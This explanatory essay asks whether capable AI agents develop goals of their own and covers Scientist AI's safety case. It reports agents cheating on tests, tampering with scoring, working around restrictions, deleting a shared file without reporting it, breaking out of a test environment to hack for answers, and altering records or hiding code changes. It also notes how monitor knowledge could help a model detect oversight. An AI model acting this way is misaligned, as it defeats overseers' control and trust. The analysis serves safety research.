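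In a later review of Soares's post, the researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that AI-safety researchers and investors were making the same observation about language models. Safety researchers were relieved that the models did not seem to pursue long-term goals on their own, while investors were disappointed that they could not found and run a company. Progress toward models that could run a company would therefore be bad news for the safety researchers. Byrnes did not think this made disaster inevitable. An AI might want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish its task, its designers might find a way to keep its persistence from ever turning against people, or people might decide not to build such systems.

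To resolve their disagreement, the two sides need to know whether an agent keeps pursuing the goal its instructions set. Commenters on the 2023 exchange could not agree on a test for this. One asked for predictions that could prove Soares wrong, and another answered that nobody yet knew how to measure whether a system was merely a tool. Agents have since become capable enough to provide some evidence.

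### Longer tasks and worked-around restrictions

The research group METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. If the horizon is four hours, the model should complete about half the tasks that take an expert four hours, though it may work much faster or slower than the expert. The measurements cover more than a hundred software tasks.

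*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of figures METR released in January 2026, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. At the newer rate, they double in less than four months. The analysis predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending, which suggests that the expansion of such training explains part of the recent rapid growth. If so, agents have been moving towards the situation in which Christiano's supporter said the comfort would disappear.

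Time horizons alone cannot settle the dispute, since both sides expected agents to get better at long tasks. They also don't measure goal depth. An expert may spend four hours on one difficult proof or on two hundred easy edits, and both count as equally long on METR's measure. How agents respond to obstacles is more informative.

In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes unintended actions its model Claude took on real websites. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction that should have made it stop. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

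This is the persistence that Soares expects of an agent good at long tasks. We can't tell from it whether Claude had a target of its own. Similarly, a contractor who climbs a fence to finish a job on time is ignoring a rule but still doing the customer's job.

An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 comes closer to answering that question. It covers incidents in which Claude models were told to carry out cyberattacks as an exercise and took offensive actions that the company considered misaligned. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. But the models kept trying to solve the assigned exercise throughout, although in some cases they tried to stop the task. They did not hide evidence of what they had done or coordinate with other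 agents.

The danger in these incidents came from a target that people had assigned, which fits Christiano's view that an agent's target comes from its instructions. That origin is less comforting than his argument implies, because an agent can do harm by pursuing the right target past the limits people meant to set.

### What cheating rates can show

Cheating is a common way for agents to get past such limits. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measured how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

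The rates differ enormously. The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others given in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
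| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the strongest agents, have the seven lowest cheating rates. Developers can evidently build a capable agent that rarely cheats on tasks like these, so being good at long tasks doesn't inevitably make agents treat rules as obstacles. This supports Byrnes's suggestion that a wish to behave well can outweigh the wish to finish a task, or at least that training can produce behaviour that looks that way.

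The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view after testing five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report on the tests, gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% to 14.1%. According to the report, AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not just on how capable the model is.

But these rates are a poor measure of wanting, because they count how often an agent cheats, while Soares's definition concerns how persistently it pursues one outcome. A model that takes an easy shortcut in half its runs and gives up in the rest would have a high cheating rate but want very little. A model would want a great deal if it worked around every technical problem until the job was done, even if it never cheated. The rates also don't separate short tasks from long ones, so they cannot show whether wanting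 goes together with longer tasks.

We also can't tell from a cheating rate what the agent was aiming for. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent may have been seeking a high score, or it may have followed its instructions literally and carelessly. Christiano's prediction that systems would come to want reward fits the first explanation. So does an incident that InternetUA recounts from July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

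One way to learn more about the target is to change the instructions and see whether the behaviour changes. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Models cheated in 33.0% of attempts when the instructions had no warning against cheating, and in 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and said that cheating would mean automatic failure.

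The instructions had a large effect, as Christiano would expect, but they did not completely change the models' targets. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after receiving a warning. Models also turned from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. When one route was blocked, some looked for another, which is how Soares expects a system with a fixed target to behave.

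Low cheating rates also call for caution. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads each run can miss cheating. According to The Decoder, AISI also warns that the risk could grow even if models cheat no more often, because more capable models could find ways of cheating that do more harm and are harder to detect.

A quotation in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the stronger claim that minor cheating is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. This has some support from an Anthropic study from August 2026, mentioned by InternetUA, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a model that cheats to finish a small task may simply not have learned which rules matter, in which case its cheating would be weak evidence that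 it would seize an opportunity for power.

The clearest support for Soares's claim about unintended targets comes from cases in which a model works against its instructions and neither the task nor a score explains why. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models that pursued their own motivations against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Some altered records or hid a change to code. Christiano's imagined system would do none of this, because its target would come entirely from the request. Anthropic offers the cases as examples for other developers to measure and guard against. They show that such targets can occur, but not how common they are or whether longer tasks make them more likely.

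## When a task requires modelling other people and their power

A model that steers a human colleague must have some idea of how the colleague will react, but a system can know one thing about people without knowing the rest. So the fact that much useful work involves other people doesn't mean that useful systems will come to understand people and power whatever their developers intend.

### Four kinds of knowledge

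A system may be able to predict what others will do. It may also represent what they believe and want, which psychologists call theory of mind. Researchers use the term situational awareness for a system's knowledge of facts about itself, such as that it is an AI model, that a company trained it and that it may be taking a test. Strategic awareness requires a fourth kind of knowledge, about what would result from having power.

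A system can predict what others will do without theory of mind. In *Position*, a critique of theory-of-mind tests, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) had a simple program predict an opponent's moves at rock, paper, scissors by counting the opponent's earlier moves. Against opponents that always made the same move, it was right 97.4% of the time, though it had no information about what an opponent might want.

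A model can have theory of mind without situational awareness. Suppose a character in a story, Anna, looks for her keys in a drawer because she did not see Ben move them. A language model can keep track of Anna's mistake without knowing what a language model is. A survey by Hieu Minh Nguyen in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that read characters' beliefs from a model's activations. Steering the model with these probes changed its answers about who believed what.

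A model can also detect something about its own situation without modelling power. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examines how models with fewer than 14 billion parameters recognise tests. The smaller ones rely heavily on a few telltale words. A model can learn to detect such words without modelling what it could do with more computers or money.

Conversely, a model can learn about politics and war without learning what an AI company is. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on English text from before 1931. Newspapers and law reports of that time are full of elections and wars, but they contain nothing about AI companies.

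The argument that AI will seek power depends on the same planner having both situational and strategic awareness. A system that knew all about coups but didn't know it ran on computers people could switch off would have no reason to protect those computers.

### What a driverless car has to know

Driving depends heavily on predicting what other people will do. Before turning across a lane, a driverless car has to estimate where an oncoming cyclist will be in a few seconds, and that estimate doesn't depend on power over people.

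Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, describes a model that generates a driving plan for the car and likely paths for other road users (Waymo, 2024). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides the model into a fast part and a slow one. The fast part builds a picture of nearby objects from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The slow part interprets complicated scenes using a vision-language model, which handles images and text together. Waymo's 2026 slides show a decoder that outputs the car's actions along with predictions about others.

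Self-driving systems model other road users mostly by predicting their movement, but unusual scenes can require some theory of mind. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* gives the example of a police officer directing traffic around a crashed vehicle. The car has to interpret hand signals and work out what other drivers are trying to do. Systems based on language models handle such scenes much better than older modular designs, but they can be too slow when a fraction of a second matters.

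By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 (82%) fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo also reports 55 (95%) fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, which implies that about three took place.

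Independent figures also favour Waymo, though less strongly. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million miles driven from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, though they did worse than human drivers in Austin. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars in Waymo's own data drove only on urban roads the company had mapped in advance.

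A system can therefore drive more safely than people on these roads without modelling power. It may still acquire some knowledge of power from how developers build it. The self-driving cars of 2021 seemed to have a very narrow model of the world, but Waymo has since added the "world knowledge" of language models to help its cars interpret what they see. A car would be strategically aware only if it used knowledge of power in planning, but its planning is limited to paths along a road.

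### Treating other people as part of the environment

For many driving decisions, an AI system can treat a cyclist as just a moving obstacle. Multi-agent learning, in which several programs learn while acting in the same world, often extends this approach by having each learner treat all the others as part of its environment.

Riemer and colleagues tested a learner of this kind at rock, paper, scissors, again with opponents that never changed their move. The learner keeps a table of how well each reply scores, given the moves in the previous round. Untried replies start with high values in the table, so the learner tries them before settling on the best. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so perfect play against these opponents scores 1 point a round. Over 100 rounds, the learner fell only 0.083 points a round short of that.

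In principle, an agent can play as well without an explicit model of its opponents as with one. Riemer and colleagues note that many learners model their opponents anyway, partly because this makes learning more stable. If an opponent is also learning, the payoff of each move keeps changing. Suppose a learner without such a model picks moves by their past payoffs. Its opponent plays rock until the learner settles on paper, and then switches to scissors. Paper still has the best record, and by the time the learner's estimates catch up, the opponent may have switched again.

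Learning from payoffs also takes many rounds. A negotiator who meets the other side only once has no past payoffs to learn from and must use general knowledge to infer what they want. Hidden information is another problem. A colleague who has not heard that a meeting has moved behaves normally until she turns up in the wrong room, so her past behaviour does not show that somebody needs to tell her.

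### Opponents in poker and Diplomacy

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017. Its strategy approximated an equilibrium, which is a strategy that no opponent can expect to beat over many hands. Libratus tracked which cards an opponent might hold by assuming that the opponent bet as it would. It did not model the individual player it faced. Overnight, it improved its replies to bet sizes the professionals had used, to close gaps in its own strategy rather than to exploit theirs.

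Equilibrium play is safe, but it misses chances to exploit predictable opponents. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time, which only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Riemer and colleagues say that playing this way for 100 rounds against such an opponent shows a profound lack of theory of mind.

Safe play of this kind is not enough in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and a player without allies usually loses. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation and chose its own moves in response. It then wrote messages based on the moves it planned to make and those it wanted the recipient to make. Across 40 online games, it ranked in the top 10% of players who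 had played more than once.

Cicero represented other players' intentions, but only for the current turn. Its developers acknowledged that it did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Nguyen's survey in *ToM4AI 2025* describes language models that consistently outplay people at Diplomacy but have difficulty with deception and persuasion. Cicero planned how to gain power over other players, but only on the game's map of Europe, and it could not represent what control of real money or computers would do for it.

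### Knowing what a partner knows and acting on it

Riemer and colleagues separate two abilities that tests of theory of mind often confuse. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, or to report what they believe and want. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own actions to them. It can be measured by regret, the reward an agent loses by not giving the best response to its partner. If the best response earns r*ₜ in round t and the agent earns rₜ, its regret over T rounds is

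Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

People who can predict what someone else will do can usually also act on that prediction. The language models that Riemer and colleagues tested, all of them now old, often could not. In rock, paper, scissors, Llama-2 70B predicted its opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but it could predict rock and still fail to play paper. Its regret was 0.971 points a round, about the same as for random play. The best of these models, Mixtral, had a regret of 0.542.

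*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on cooperation in a simulated house. Nearly all of its 300 tasks are for two or three agents. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. One agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in while another is carrying the object. The agents succeed if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another one knows, which tests literal theory of mind.

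To separate poor theory of mind from poor execution, the researchers first gave the agents all the private information and discarded any task they still failed. Seven models then attempted each task three times. On the hard half of the benchmark, no model completed any task in all three attempts, though the models answered an average of 45.0% of the belief questions correctly. In 37 of 40 failures the researchers examined, the agents mishandled who knew what. In one, an agent named the right cabinet only after its partners had used up their messages and put the object somewhere else.

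Comparing 0% with 45% exaggerates the gap, because the 0% counts only three successes in a row, while the 45% is an average over single attempts. The table gives single-attempt averages for both.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
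| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

The gap on the hard tasks is still large, but it results partly from how the researchers made them. They showed a program examples, 90% of which models had already failed, and had it write new tasks. For the standard tasks that share was 80%, and both Gemini models completed these tasks more often than they answered belief questions correctly. Some runs of the last three models in the table are missing and count as failures. The results do support the view that a model's literal and functional theory of mind can differ, but either one can be stronger.

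Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested whether explicitly predicting a partner's actions helps. They had a simulated person and a robot, each controlled by a language model, share 1,000 household tasks without sending messages. Letting each see what the other was doing when they were in the same room reduced wasted effort for all four models tested. Requiring each to predict the other's next action before choosing its own lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. The prediction prompts also described the partner's tools, so the extra text may explain some of the drop.

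Cooperation in a house may therefore need little theory of mind as long as partners can see each other. Szlatincsán and colleagues warn that good coordination doesn't prove that an agent models its partner's mind, even if the agent often mentions the partner in its reasoning. Neither household study tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so the low scores may be out of date.

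### What different kinds of work demand

The table below sorts some kinds of work by the knowledge they seem to require. The entries are judgements, and most have not been tested by experiment.

| Work | Others' behaviour | Others' beliefs and aims | Own situation as an AI | What power would bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures | No | No | No | No |
| Proving theorems | No | No | No | No |
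| City driving | Yes | In unusual scenes | No | No |
| Negotiating a contract | Yes | Yes | Limits of its authority | Within the deal |
| Company strategy | Yes | Yes | If it acts on its own advice | Yes |
| Military planning | Yes | Yes | If it acts on its own advice | Yes |

Scientific work such as predicting how a protein folds or proving a theorem can be extremely valuable without requiring any knowledge of people. Whether the result is correct doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Explaining a proof to students does require knowledge of people, because a good explanation depends on what they already know.

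Negotiation requires some modelling of both people and power. A negotiator has to estimate what the other side would accept and what it believes about the alternatives. Bargaining power matters too, but often only in a narrow sense, such as which side can more easily walk away.

Corporate and military strategy includes many narrower tasks. Setting a price may require only a forecast of what customers will buy, and a supply route can be planned much like a delivery route. Deciding whether to buy a rival firm, however, requires judging what control of the rival would make possible and how regulators and competitors would react. Planning a military campaign also requires anticipating an enemy that is trying to conceal its aims. Nguyen's survey cites simulated war games in which language models escalated conflicts unpredictably, sometimes to nuclear exchanges. A model's readiness to write a military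 plan is therefore weak evidence that it foresees the plan's consequences.

In all of this work, the power belongs to the client. A system can advise on a takeover bid without knowing anything about how it could be shut down. But an agent that carries out its own advice needs to know things such as what it may spend, which files it may change and who can overrule it. It could then apply what it knows about power to its own position.

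### Keeping a system ignorant of its position

A developer might try to prevent this by removing the relevant text from the training data. Experiments with other kinds of dangerous knowledge are encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents about biology that could help someone make weapons. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models contained much less knowledge of these topics and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They were also substantially resistant to further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material.

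Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing, while the model kept its useful abilities. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). Their largest models then needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine, and the method worked better as models grew.

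Knowledge of power is harder to isolate than knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. The details of virology fit that description, but lessons about power appear in history books, novels and court judgments. Filtering out those texts would make a general model much less useful.

Talkie gives some idea of how hard it is to exclude a subject from a model's training data. Levine and colleagues tried to exclude everything written after 1930, which is a much clearer boundary than "anything about power". But the model still learned some details of World War II and the United Nations, because some modern text got past the filter. Excluding modern text also made the model weaker at some tasks. It did about as well as a twin trained on modern web text at basic language and arithmetic, but far worse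 at learning to program from examples.

Models can sometimes infer information that was filtered out of their training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that a model worked out from hints scattered across its training documents that an unnamed city was Paris, though such inferences were unreliable, especially in smaller models. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned facts about fictional chatbots and used them to infer which chatbot had produced text in its training data, but a smaller version of the model could not. A developer who relies on gaps in a model's knowledge therefore has to expect larger models to fill more of them.

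A model can also get information during use that was left out of its training. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered biology questions well when given a relevant abstract. An agent with web access could read about its developer, and its instructions may identify it as an AI and name who supervises it. Many models already have some information about their situation. All the models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) represent tests and real use differently at some layers.

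Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closest to filtering out knowledge of an AI's own position. They removed most discussion of AI from the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but kept basic facts about the technology. They gave the model scenarios with two options, one of which would help an AI to preserve itself, gain resources or pursue a similar aim against its developers' wishes. The filtered model chose this option 31% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. A third model, trained on unfiltered text plus invented documents about AIs that behaved well, chose it 9% of the time.

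These scenarios describe the model's position to it, so they measure its inclinations, not whether it could have worked out that position alone. The models were also too small to act as agents. Even so, the results suggest that giving a model good examples may discourage it from seeking power more than keeping it ignorant does. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filters that remove particular facts. For example, knowing how monitors read a model's reasoning could help the model tell when people are watching.

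*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls changes to training data a powerful way to control what models can do, but warns that experiments with them can be expensive and error-prone. How much a developer can leave out of the data depends on the system's task. A protein model can learn from sequences and structures alone, so it would lose nothing if it never saw the news. A system that advises a company on buying a rival needs to understand control, so the system's developer can withhold little more than the details of how people supervise it.

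## Whether a powerful predictor can do without goals

A model trained only on protein data can also do without goals. Its developers train it on a fixed set of proteins whose structures laboratories have measured, adjusting it to bring its predictions closer to the measurements. The predictions do not change the proteins, so the model cannot lower its error by influencing them. A weather model can learn from past observations in the same way, and its forecasts do not affect the weather.

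Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks developers could extend this arrangement to a predictor that answers questions about almost anything. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, compared such a predictor to a weather model, which has no preferences about the weather. But people act on forecasts about elections, share prices and other people's behavior, so a general predictor can change the events it predicts. It could then also lower its error by making those events easier to predict.

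### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose phone makers are deciding whether to adopt a new charging plug. Each wants to use whatever the others use, so they all follow an AI system's public forecast. If the system gives a probability p that the plug will become the standard, the actual probability becomes 3p² − 2p³.

A forecast is accurate here only if it equals the probability it brings about, so p = 3p² − 2p³. Rearranging gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, which has the solutions 0, 0.5 and 1. An honest forecaster could announce any of the three and be accurate.

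They don't score equally well, though. Log loss, a common penalty for forecasts, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right.

| Announced probability | Real probability after the announcement | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
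| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Forecasts below 0.5 mirror these, so announcing 0 also brings the loss to zero. If developers reward the system for the scores of its published forecasts, they reward it for announcing 0 or 1. The system would then determine whether the plug succeeds, even though nobody gave it a preference about the outcome.

The best-scoring forecast can even be inaccurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. But under log loss, the best-scoring forecast is about 97%, which leads to a real chance of about 94%. Exaggerating makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it improves the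 AI's score overall by making the run closer to certain.

Changing the scoring rule does not fully solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues studied strictly proper rules, under which a forecaster does best only by reporting honestly when forecasts have no effect on events. For yes-or-no questions, they found rules that keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, provided there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But these rules penalise an error at some probabilities vastly more than the same error at others, and they can still give one accurate forecast a higher score than another. For questions with three or more possible answers, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

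A better remedy is to treat outcomes as fixed during training. If the plug succeeds 65% of the time after a forecast of 60%, the system learns to forecast 65%, but it is not rewarded for changing the odds. Once it forecasts 65%, the real probability rises to 72%, and further rounds raise it to 80%, 90% and eventually almost 100%. A first forecast of 40% would lead towards zero instead. The forecasts still affect the market, but the result depends on the first forecast, and training does not optimize for the most predictable outcome.

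### Older designs for safe oracles

Researchers were trying to build safe oracles long before language models. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier work looked for ways to contain a fully formed superintelligence so that it could only answer questions. Containment does not address the bank-run problem, because the answers themselves can influence events.

Another approach is to ask the oracle about a world that its answer cannot affect, such as how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the estimate. This removes the reason to manipulate depositors, but the estimate may be badly wrong once they read it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. If each predictor's score is its own result minus its rival's, making an event easier to predict raises both results equally, so neither score improves.

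### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* introduced Bengio's own design, Scientist AI, in 2025 as a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. In mid-2026, Bengio and colleagues, many of them at LawZero, a non-profit he founded, published a formal safety case for the design's central component, the Predictor. The Predictor takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true.

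The design is meant to address two ways language models may pick up goals that nobody chose. The models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward them for answers that people like.

To prevent imitation, software would sort the training text before the Predictor trains on it. It would mark measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems as facts, and turn almost everything else into a record that somebody said it. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025.

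The Predictor then has to explain why people said what they did, and it must always consider the possibility that the claim is true. If thousands of doctors write that smoking causes cancer, the simplest explanation is that it does. This trains the Predictor to judge facts even in fields where the software has marked few statements as factual. A user can ask the Predictor whether a claim is true, while a language model might only reproduce what a person would say about it.

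The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior. To calculate one, a reasoner starts with many theories of the world, gives each a prior probability, and then shifts weight towards those that best explain the data. Its forecast is the average of the theories' forecasts, weighted by their updated probabilities. The exact calculation is far too large, so a neural network approximates it. A second learned component, the Explainer, helps by proposing statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor evaluates whether each is true. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because it has no aim besides fitting the evidence. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

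Separate code, called a scaffold, controls what happens to the Predictor's answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% probability. The scaffold then queries the Predictor for the probability of an outcome the designers have marked as harmful, both if this figure is released and if it is not. The Predictor estimates a 30% risk from releasing it, which is far too high, so the scaffold withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues call this check a guardrail. It could also block dangerous actions by other companies' AI agents.

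The scaffold handles self-fulfilling forecasts too. In the 2025 proposal, the system could make predictions about an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no influence. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and the scaffold looks for one that would stay accurate after publication. If there are several, it chooses by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the announcement with the lowest predicted harm. Under that rule, it would announce to depositors a 10% chance of a bank run rather than a 90% chance. In the case of the charging plug, no option is clearly more harmful, so whoever writes the rule may in effect have to choose the winner, though people can see how the choice was made.

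### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor's training must be consequence-invariant, meaning the effects of its published answers never influence how developers update it or which version they keep. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict a World Cup result. He could make his prediction correct by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for making predictions come true, though the Predictor may still be able to affect the result.

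Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains that training must exclude two kinds of feedback. One is real interaction, in which the system learns from its errors on forecasts that people have already reacted to. The other is anticipated interaction, in which the system works out how a biased answer now could reduce its errors later. Developers may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as further observations to explain.

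The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, as the guardrail requires. Ordinary language-model training on a fixed collection of text also largely satisfies the rule. The clearest violations come later, when developers reward a model for pleasing people or completing tasks.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule. Roughly, if two possible futures are equally likely and differ only by a symmetry, training must treat them alike. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. Left and right are mirror images, so a predictor that respects this symmetry cannot steer the marker towards +5 from every position, because any pull towards +5 on one side must come with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. But it could steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror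 image. The mathematical rule therefore excludes many hidden targets, but not all.

Selecting predictors for accuracy could also favor those that influence events, even after training ends. A company might keep the version whose published forecasts had proved most accurate, but the rule forbids this because that version may have done well by steering events. Customers could make a similar selection without breaking any rule. If they left services with poor records, the surviving services would tend to be those whose forecasts made the world more predictable. The safety case restricts what developers do during training, so it offers little protection against selection by customers.

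### The safety bound and what it assumes

Even if training never rewards influence, it might produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would raise the probability of a specified harm above a limit set by its designers. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces such a predictor.

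Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by how far they are from the training target. Some share of each group is dangerous, and training may increase that share. The upper bound on the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is the largest dangerous share in any group at the start, multiplied by the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share in any group. For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each group at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

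The proof takes only a few lines of algebra. It is harder to show that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but do not prove it, and they accept that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice.

They argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users badly, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all.

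Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. The example depends heavily on that assumption, however, because a single hidden goal inside the network could cause all 10,000 errors. According to the safety case itself, dangerous predictors could also be much more common if the harmful errors barely affected the quantity that training measures.

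Even if dangerous predictors are rare, training could still produce one. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared them to winning strategies in Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a game takes about 100 moves, random play would win with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet AlphaGo's developers found a winning strategy, because training rewarded the program for winning. The safety case therefore depends heavily on the claim that nothing in the Predictor's training favours dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect that, without a reward for real-world effects, any increase in the share of dangerous predictors would come from accidental correlations, which they expect to be weak. Researchers could disprove the claim of rarity by finding many dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, but failing to find them would not prove it.

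The argument for safety has other requirements:

- The ideal posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail. This is not automatic, because many answers that each add a little risk could add up to a large one.
- Nobody may have picked the prior or the training data in order to steer the Predictor's answers.
- Statements must keep their ordinary meanings inside the system. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the plan might prove hardest, he named the possibility that these meanings would drift.

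LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the Predictor. The theorem applies to only one predictor at a time, so it does not establish what happens when several interact.

### Planning what to compute

Some questions are too hard to answer in one step. To estimate whether a mathematical conjecture is true, a system may have to choose which intermediate results to try, abandon dead ends and decide when to stop. This is a kind of planning, and training can produce it inside a network even when nobody designed the network to plan. The Explainer does some of this planning explicitly when it selects statements to consider.

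Planning a calculation differs from planning to change the world, but the distinction is harder to maintain once the system can use tools, because a database search or a laboratory experiment is also an action. Bengio and colleagues would allow a tool call only if it reduces the error on the current question, and would pass its result to the Predictor only as information. But extra computing power would also reduce that error, so the scaffold must limit which tools are available as well as what the system uses them for.

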